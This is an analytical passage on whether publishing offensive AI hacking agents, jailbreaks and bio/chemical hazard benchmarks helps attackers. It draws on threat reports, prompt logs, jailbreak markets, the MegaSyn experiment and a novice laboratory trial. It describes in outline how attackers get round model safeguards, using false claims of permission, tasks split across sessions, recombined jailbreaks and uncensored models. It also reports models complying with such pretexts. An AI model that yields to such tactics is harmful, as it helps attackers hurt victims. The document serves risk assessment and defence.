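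This estimate is harder to make because other frameworks are also public. Anyone releasing a new one can argue that it makes no difference because attackers already have ARTEX, PentAGI and others. But ARTEX's documentation cited CAIRN as a design reference, so each release can also make the next one easier to build. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider a rule for the whole field fits this case well. If nobody had published a framework, attackers would have had only their own systems and whatever they could build from general-purpose agents. Some campaigns would still have been possible, but probably for fewer groups and at a later date.

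Defenders also benefit, because companies can use the same frameworks to find their own weaknesses, although nobody seems to have counted how many they have fixed. The frameworks also leave traces, such as sign-in attempts spaced exactly one second apart, and Google describes the agents as noisy. They become harder to detect when attackers modify the software. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 families of copies and found that the agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. Lists of known addresses therefore soon go out of date, and defenders have to detect the agents by their behaviour instead.

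### Agents from research groups

Two academic projects are closer to what AI safety teams build, and their creators made opposite decisions about release.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, tested whether a model could exploit flaws that were public but that many users had not yet patched. The researchers collected 15 such flaws and gave GPT-4 a simple scaffold with web access, a terminal and a way to run code. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 when given the public description of each flaw, but only one without the descriptions. The other models they tried exploited none.

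The scaffold took 91 lines of code, and the prompt was 1,056 tokens, or several hundred words. OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues not to publish the prompt, so they offered it only on request. Withholding it probably hindered attackers very little. A skilled reader now knew that GPT-4 could do the job with common components, and could write another prompt in a few days. Bostrom calls this kind of knowledge an idea hazard. PentestGPT had also been public since 2023.

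Withholding the prompt did make the result harder to check. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that simple exploits for many of the flaws were already online, where an agent with web access could find them. If so, the experiment measured the agent's ability to find and assemble existing exploits more than its ability to devise new ones. Other researchers could have tested this more easily if they had the full agent, including its prompt. This difference hardly matters, though, to an attacker who only wants a working exploit.

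The second project was ARTEMIS, by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the safety of models. A supervising agent creates as many helpers as it needs and writes their instructions, and a separate component checks findings before submitting them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with ten professional testers on a university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall, behind one professional. Simpler scaffolds, such as OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

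The test was easier than a real attack because the university's security staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that had graphical interfaces. Even so, the test was among the strongest evidence at the time that a published scaffold could match trained testers.

Lin and colleagues released the ARTEMIS code in December 2025 so that defenders would have an open tool of this quality. Attackers already had access to HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, which were public, but Lin and colleagues had not tested either on the same network, and ARTEMIS may have been better. A year later, ARTEMIS was not among the frameworks named in CISA's guide. That is mildly reassuring, although an investigator could easily miss a modified copy.

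The difference may lie in the tools' purpose. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI come with consoles for running operations, and CyberStrikeAI can direct an implant that stays on the victim's machine. A research agent mainly has to find flaws and record them for scoring. An attacker would have to add the missing operational features, and Litvak found that attackers tended to pass over tools that took real understanding to use. AI models now make such features easier to add, so a safety team shouldn't count on this protection for long.

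The evidence from ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI therefore only partly applies to AI safety teams. It applies almost fully to what happens after release, because a research group is no more able than ThreatBook to recall copies. It is less useful for predicting how many attackers will adopt a given agent, since adoption seems to depend on convenience and publicity as well as test scores.

A published agent can also become more dangerous over time, because anyone can connect it to a newer model and get better attacks with few other changes. But better models need less help from a framework, so the framework may contribute less to the result. A team deciding whether to publish an agent would have to test it with the strongest model attackers can get, then test the same model with only an ordinary general-purpose scaffold. The difference would roughly measure what the release adds, and the team would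 need to repeat both tests with each new generation of models.

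## Published jailbreaks and what attackers actually use

An attacker who downloads an agentic framework still needs a model that will follow the framework's instructions. The best models often refuse, and people have published well over a thousand jailbreaks to get around those refusals. Criminals can read these jailbreaks as easily as safety teams can, but a published jailbreak makes criminals more capable only if they use it and could not have got the same help more simply.

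### Why researchers collect and automate jailbreaks

A collection of known jailbreaks lets testers repeat the same attacks on each new model. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, ran its catalogue against three Anthropic models. It found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Claude Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 before 0DIN had finished. Developers can also train a model against known jailbreaks, so new ones may not have become as scarce as these figures suggest.

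HackAgent, an open-source toolkit, automates the search for new jailbreaks by having one AI model attack another and scoring the answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used it to test four families of attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests.

The nonprofit FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as hacking or biology. The toolkit recombined parts of known jailbreaks into several hundred thousand prompts. An attacker using it could jailbreak xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way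 would cost more than $14,000.

A jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on others. CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on the most advanced commercial systems. Such a result is scientifically useful because it points to a weakness that models share, perhaps from similar training. It also lets academics who can't see inside a commercial model study its weaknesses on a model they can download.

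Transfer helps attackers for much the same reasons. They can develop a jailbreak on their own computers, where no provider will notice the failed attempts and close their accounts, and then use it on a commercial model. Transfer also complicates coordinated disclosure, because a jailbreak that works on many models may affect many developers, some of whom may never fix it. The researchers who found the PHP flaws had one main vendor to warn.

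### What attackers' prompt logs show

Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a log of prompts on the user's machine. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, collected logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, August 2026) reported that the logs contained no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

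Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes attackers who took a little more trouble. They hid the overall purpose of a project or saved a claim of permission so that they didn't have to repeat it. Attackers can think of either tactic without a published jailbreak.

Refusals made little difference. One model refused to help a novice build software for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic functions. The novice eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model completed the task.

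The attackers' skill limited them more than the safeguards did. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), skilled attackers used AI to automate the search for zero-days, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. A better jailbreak would not have taught the novices what to do next. One French-speaking attacker, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate developer, used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The system scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54.

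Claims of permission probably work so well in computer security because most of them are true. Biasini told Axios that models have to support people who research flaws or run red teams for a living. But in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out that in most areas of AI safety, few people who ask for dangerous detail should have it, so a model can refuse by default without doing much harm. Someone asking about pathogens may therefore gain much less by simply claiming permission, and a jailbreak may matter more.

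A separate hacking case fits the Talos findings. Check Point Research (2026) described Bissa Scanner, a system for attacking websites in bulk that was used in more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Its operator used Claude to read and debug the code and to decide which stolen access was most valuable. The investigators documented no jailbreak.

### An attacker who had a jailbreaking module

Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework that includes a jailbreaking module. People who install such a framework get the jailbreaks even if they weren't looking for them, so published jailbreaks do reach attackers.

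The operator mainly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model with few safeguards, through DeepSeek's own paid interface. Unit 42 lists the jailbreaking module as available but doesn't describe the operator using it. The operator also tested Claude Code's connection and gave Codex access to folders that held exploit code. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards the most permissive model.

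The DeepSeek agent chose which flaws to exploit, found possible targets and tried to break in with little human help, but it never succeeded. The operator had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 blames the agent's failures on how the targets were set up, such as login requirements on the pages it needed. A stronger model might also have failed against those targets, although it might have chosen better ones.

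The module was probably of little use to this operator, because DeepSeek was already cooperating. This is less certain for Codex. The operator had turned off Codex's local record-keeping, so Unit 42 recovered no conversations and could not tell whether Codex had helped with the exploits. Anyone who wanted to use Codex for the whole campaign would have had much more reason to look for a working jailbreak.

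### From shared prompts to a market

People who had nothing to do with safety research were already producing jailbreaks in 2023. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *Do Anything Now* (2023), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from four online platforms. More than 800 accounts had created or shared them, and 28 of them had refined their prompts for over 100 days. The best prompts succeeded 95% of the time against the models behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of these had stayed online for more than 240 days. When models were that weak, a researcher who published another simple jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers already had.

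Criminals soon began to sell access to language models as well as prompts. *Malla* (Zilong Lin and colleagues, 2024) covered 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023. It identified 14 services that used language models for criminal purposes, some of which abused the public interfaces of mainstream models. Cisco Talos later reported that criminals favoured mainstream models because uncensored ones took too much computing power to be very useful, and because many people who claimed to sell purpose-built criminal models were swindling their customers.

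The trade continued in 2026, often under misleading labels:

- Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that resold jailbroken access to Grok on the open web.
- ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Xantharox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built attack system, ran on public models such as Gemini and on free tools including HexStrike AI.
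- Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, follows a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim, who posted a jailbreaking tutorial in March 2026 and was promoting an automated tool for finding website flaws by June. The tutorial also recommended other models to try when Claude refused.

Demand for jailbreaks looks strong. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, reports that of more than 7,400 AI-related posts studied on underground sites, over 77% were about getting round the restrictions on public models. The Talos logs seem to conflict with this because the two sources capture different people. Someone whose first request succeeds has no reason to ask a forum for help, so forum posts overstate how often attackers need a jailbreak.

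Attackers can also avoid jailbreaking altogether. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* finds that interest is moving from jailbreaks to uncensored open-weight models, which are weaker but more predictable and can run privately. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that can generate malware. One forum seller offered less restricted accounts, meant for vetted security teams, at prices that rose from $140 to $600. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real. If they were, their price would limit what many criminals would pay for a jailbreak.

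Nobody seems to have traced how many of the jailbreaks on these markets came from published research. Trim presented the methods in the tutorial as learned from experience, and hobbyists and criminals have obvious reasons to develop their own jailbreaks.

### What permissive models do to counterfactual uplift

In September 2026 Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers, sent six models 1,849 prompts about hacking. People wrote the prompts to cover eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 ways of trying to get a model to cooperate. Another AI model marked an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues report that the worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

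The 44% figure probably understates how permissive an open-weight model is in practice, since an attacker can try again after a refusal or remove the safeguards. But the test measured whether the model would answer more than how well it could. An answer can be specific enough to act on and still be worse than a stronger model's.

Easy alternatives reduce counterfactual uplift because an attacker gains only the difference between the two models. Suppose an attacker could do J units of harm with a jailbroken closed model and A units with the best permissive one. The jailbreak then adds

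J − A

and not J. If J is 10 and A is 9, the jailbreak adds one unit of harm. If A is only 2, it adds eight. This difference is h in the earlier expression n(1 − r)h.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

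In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The safeguards on the open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched. A jailbreak for a closed model therefore adds little for most hackers if the model was released more than seven months before the best open-weight one.

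Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress has made it pointless to dispute who should have access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model. But open-weight models' lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best models first, and the lag may grow. UK AISI does not know whether open-weight developers will soon match the large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release its weights in late July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

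Attackers' behaviour also suggests that permissive models are not yet a full substitute. An expert told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take considerable expertise and computing power to run (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Hosted services such as DeepSeek's remove much of that obstacle, but evidence from providers also points to a preference for closed models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over one year, which were only some of the accounts it banned.

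Anyone who uses the argument from permissive models to defend publishing jailbreaks must also accept that the closed model's safeguards do little good. If J − A is close to zero, attackers can go elsewhere, so neither the safeguards nor a jailbreak that defeats them changes the amount of harm much. If the safeguards do prevent a lot of harm, a public jailbreak brings much of it back until the developer fixes the flaw. ReliaQuest argues that imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they push attackers onto weaker models. On that view, a jailbreak that lets attackers stay with the stronger model does harm.

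### Where a jailbreak is worth more

Both the Talos logs and the Hermes Agent server were found because attackers were careless. More careful attackers might use better jailbreaks, or they might run private models and need none, so it is hard to say which way this skews the evidence. The logs also come from models that accepted simple excuses. Attackers will use the easiest method that works, so if plain claims of permission stop working, more of them will have a reason to look for a real jailbreak.

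The cost of finding a jailbreak shows roughly what publishing one is worth to an attacker. By FAR.AI's estimates, publishing a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would save each reader about $58. Publishing one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would save each reader more than $14,000 and give them a more capable model than any permissive alternative. The estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit but makes little other effort. The savings would be larger for attackers without the toolkit and smaller for experts.

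Experts can still break the strongest models. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI's team has jailbroken every frontier model it has tested, although better safeguards have made this much harder. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak differed 40-fold between two models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. UK AISI also broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours, and for longer agent tasks within days.

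A state-backed group could probably hire people with similar skills, but most criminal groups could not. Publishing a universal jailbreak for a leading model would therefore help competent criminals most, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. This is one reason UK AISI and researchers in confidential bounty programmes report their findings privately to developers.

A partial test of this came in June 2026. Within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. 0DIN describes another jailbreak that a well-known hobbyist had published online. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak, not a universal one, and CNAS considers its severity unresolved.

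Attackers do not seem to have gained much. ZeroFox, a security company, found people on Telegram offering jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 that month, but none for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking cases up to August 2026, all involving the company's less heavily guarded models. However, Fable 5 had been available for only about two months by then, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. The withdrawal also meant that any attacker with a working jailbreak lost access within days, so the episode can't show what would have happened if a jailbreak had stayed public and unfixed for longer.

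## Biological and chemical tests

A method of making a pathogen or a nerve agent keeps working for as long as people are vulnerable to the result, whereas a developer can block a published jailbreak or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, withdraw the model. One successful use of such a method could kill far more people than any computer break-in has.

The main protection is that someone has to make the weapon. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the US think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an attacker's skills, money, materials and equipment to a ladder up to it. Written knowledge can add rungs to the ladder, but it can't supply a laboratory or materials. An answer key might therefore be worthless to a novice but valuable to a trained scientist who lacks only a few details. Governments can restrict access to some of what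 an attacker still needs, for example by having DNA suppliers screen their orders. But CSIS notes that an update to the US screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished in 2026.

Hands-on skill adds a factor to the earlier expression for what attackers gain. The added harm becomes

n(1 − r)qh

where q is the chance that someone who uses the material can complete the physical work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people try to use a leaked answer key, 99% of them would soon have found an equivalent, and one in 10,000 could do the laboratory work. The leak then causes 0.001 extra attacks on average. If each attack killed a million people, that would still amount to 1,000 expected deaths. Nobody can estimate q to within a factor of 100, and moving it that far in either direction changes the answer to 10 deaths or 100,000. People can therefore agree that an attack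 is very unlikely and still disagree strongly about publishing.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Sometimes a test produces the thing it is testing for, and the clearest example is nuclear. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, US analysts began to worry about an unspecified "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory in California, tested whether a few capable physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the attempt from May 1964 to April 1967.

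The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified US documents, describes how the experiment worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the design, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a weapons designer's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

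The team chose the harder of two basic designs, partly because it was more interesting. Two critics pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, did not tell them that it would have worked until after their final briefing. The explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

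US law treats a nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. The laboratory had given the physicists security clearances at the start so that they could lawfully know any design they produced. It could tell outsiders only that the team had used unclassified sources and had succeeded. When the Department of Energy later released the reports, it removed the design and the list of publications the team had consulted. Those publications were already public, but the list would have shown which of them mattered, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

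The secrecy probably made little difference to a government that wanted a bomb. The report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. A government that could pay for that could also have hired good physicists, though Frank doubted that just any three would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A terrorist group with stolen material would have gained much more from a finished design. Decades later, Selden still thought such a group could build a weapon with enough technical skill and resources.

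The result doesn't necessarily conflict with MacKenzie's finding that a recruit needed about five years beside senior designers to become useful. Those recruits were learning to design modern warheads, while the Nth Country team's weapon was too big to fit on a missile. The published literature was enough for a crude first design, and the team also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not.

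### A drug-discovery model with its scoring reversed

No similar law covers most research in biology or chemistry, so the people who run hazardous tests usually decide for themselves what to keep secret. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that uses AI to find new drugs, had to make that decision after the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about misuse.

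The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewards predicted effectiveness against the target disease and penalises predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins changed the scoring so that it rewarded predicted toxicity too, and steered the search towards compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that this took a little programming, public data, a 2015 Mac and less than six hours of computing. The software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the chosen threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data, as well as many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than VX.

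Urbina and Ekins did not narrow down the list, work out how to make the molecules, or make any themselves. Both wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program.

The experiment is weak evidence that the new molecules are toxic, because the model had learned about toxicity mostly from pesticides, pollutants and drugs. The proposed molecules differed a lot from these, so its predictions were extrapolations. The search also proposed real nerve agents, which is better evidence that it was moving toward dangerous molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, similarly says that the experiment established how easily someone can redirect such a system, but not that its new molecules are poisonous.

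Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi published a short account in 2022. They withheld details of the scoring from readers but made them available to the journal's reviewers. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins, describes several rounds of cuts. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which runs the conference, approved the text before submission. The authors removed some details, and the editor and reviewers removed more. After five months, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors. Because of the cuts, this mistake did little harm.

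The article probably did not help anyone make a weapon. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because so many agents are already known. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Someone who wants to use a nerve agent has to obtain the ingredients, make it safely and deliver it, and a list of untested molecules does not help with any of these steps.

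Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. A new molecule might also escape controls that rely on lists of known chemicals. These advantages would mainly help a well-equipped programme, which could probably have come up with the idea itself because similar software and data were already public.

The article spread the idea through newspapers and broadcasters in several countries. Ekins also spoke to White House officials, the FBI and the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, so the publicity reached people who could act on it. Ekins and his co-authors recommended that companies vet users and offer such software through a controlled interface, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature without evidence that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Ekins later asked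 whether the work should have been done at all. Officials could have been warned privately, but it would have been harder to reach the companies that make and use such software that way, and they also needed the warning.

### One question set published, another restricted

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public test of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues built it from questions on the precursors and components of that knowledge and on neighbouring topics. The biology questions follow the stages of a weapon project, from choosing an agent to testing it, but cover the agent's release only through historical cases. Li and colleagues left some areas of dual-use biology off the list of topics because even naming them in public might be unwise.

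Experts from at least two organisations checked the quality of each question. Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for hazards. Lawyers then checked the set against US export controls. The set cost at least $48 a question to produce. A later version has 3,668 questions, about 500 fewer than the original.

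This filtering removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to test whether the public questions were a good substitute. The two models they tested scored similarly on both sets. This is good evidence that a proxy can measure a model's hazardous knowledge without anyone publishing the hazardous questions, but it covers only two models, both small by current standards.

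Publication gave researchers a shared target for "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Li and colleagues reduced the score of one open model, Yi-34B, on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell much less, from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the method also removed introductory virology, which a medical student might need, from a smaller model. An automated jailbreak that had worked on Yi-34B within 50 steps still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on the altered version, though Li and colleagues tried this on only one biology question and one hacking question. Later researchers restored much of the removed knowledge by training such models further.

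Attackers probably gained almost nothing from these questions, because the experts had mostly kept information that a low-skilled person could find online. Publication did more to weaken the benchmark than to help attackers. Developers can accidentally include its questions in training data, and it no longer separates the best models well. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Lennart Justen found that leading models had matched or passed experts on its biology questions and that scores had levelled off below 100%. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions.

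The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems that come up in a virology laboratory. Jasper Götting and colleagues at the nonprofit SecureBio and other organisations introduced it in April 2025 with 322 questions, many with images. Dozens of virologists contributed. The answers, like those to OpenAI's unpublished troubleshooting questions, draw on experience that textbooks seldom cover. SecureBio shares the questions selectively instead of posting them.

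The VCT's builders also excluded explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a new model called Beam. Restricting access is therefore a second layer of protection. It also keeps the questions out of training data, which makes a high score more meaningful, but it means that few outsiders can check the test. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Outsiders without access have no good way to tell whether this low score reflects extremely hard questions, some debatable answers, or strict marking, which counts a partly correct answer as wrong.

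OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed Beam among the highest-performing models on the text-only part, where experts scored 21.1%. The version of the test used for Beam had 279 questions, but 172 needed images, so the text-only part had just 107. One extra correct answer therefore raises a model's score by almost a percentage point, and small differences between the leading models mean little.

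When a test becomes too easy, developers need a harder one, which may cover more dangerous knowledge. Beam's developers also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar practical questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons. A leaked answer key to that test would probably help a trained attacker more than the VCT's would, and far more than anything in WMDP. The argument for publishing WMDP therefore doesn't apply to its successors. Restricted access suits the harder tests better, as long as some independent experts can still see the questions.

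### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's score on any of these tests doesn't show what a person could do with its help. One UK experiment that CSIS describes did test people, but they only had to write a plan for recovering a virus, not carry it out. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with people who had only the internet.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston to work in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers had switched off the filters that normally block some biology questions. Participants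 could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The five tasks together represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was accurate measuring. The next three were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the main outcome was success at all three. The last was an analysis. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

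Almost everyone failed, far more often than experts had expected:

| Success at all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the trial, four people succeeded with AI and five without. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it provides better evidence about a large benefit than a small one. In the framework proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues, the uplift ratio was 0.79, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 2.62. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect. An effect that large looks unlikely for these participants and models.

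Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. In a model that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

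AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials. Participants couldn't always recognise a bad answer. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists traditionally pick up from a mentor. So some tacit knowledge is easier to pass on than the term suggests, at least when a novice can watch someone do the work and practise it for weeks in a well-equipped laboratory.

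The result applies to models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since better tools built around a model could help novices more. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into a single process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project.

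### Whether the trial trained its participants

Participants in the trial did learn laboratory skills. By the end, 95 of the 153 had successfully grown cells, and nine had completed all three core tasks. If the AI group had done only as well as the internet group, about 85 of the 153 would have grown cells. Far more people therefore learned because of the free laboratory, materials and practice time than because of AI.

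The safeguards limited how useful those skills would be to an attacker. Participants worked with cells free of human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease. Hong and colleagues also made the tasks biologically separate, so nobody used the product of one task to make something more dangerous in the next. An ethics board approved the trial. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the results and gave permission. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board, so it wasn't fully independent of the AI industry.

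Substitutes like these make a trial safer but less informative. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that success on a harmless task may not predict success on a dangerous one, and suggest first testing whether success on one harmless task predicts performance on similar harmless tasks. They also recommend that government AI institutes register the plans for such studies in a restricted archive, so that reviewers can see sensitive methods before the public does. Hong and colleagues registered their plans on a public website, which seems reasonable when every task is harmless.

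The training probably added almost nothing to what participants could have learned elsewhere. American universities award more than 100,000 biology degrees a year, and many of those students learn the same techniques. Half of the participants were already studying biological sciences. Hong and colleagues list no background check in their published eligibility rules, but someone who wanted these skills for an attack could enrol in a course. The participants also lost access to the laboratory when the trial ended.

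The transcripts may be more useful to an attacker than anything a participant remembers. The AI group averaged 23 prompts per person per day, or roughly 65,000 over the whole trial. The transcripts record which explanations helped novices and which left them stuck, so someone could use them to train a better laboratory tutor. When the tasks are harmless, the risk is small, and such a tutor might even help students. A trial that used a real pathogen, or took novices through the whole process, would produce much more dangerous transcripts and give participants a much rarer skill. It would be closer to the Nth Country Experiment, but no law would automatically make the results secret.

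### US biodefence projects that built threats

Some government researchers have built the threat itself, or parts of it. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret US projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs, using harmless substitutes.
- In Bacchus, the Defense Department assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on open sale, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It produced only harmless relatives of anthrax.
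- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to check whether the US vaccine still worked against it.

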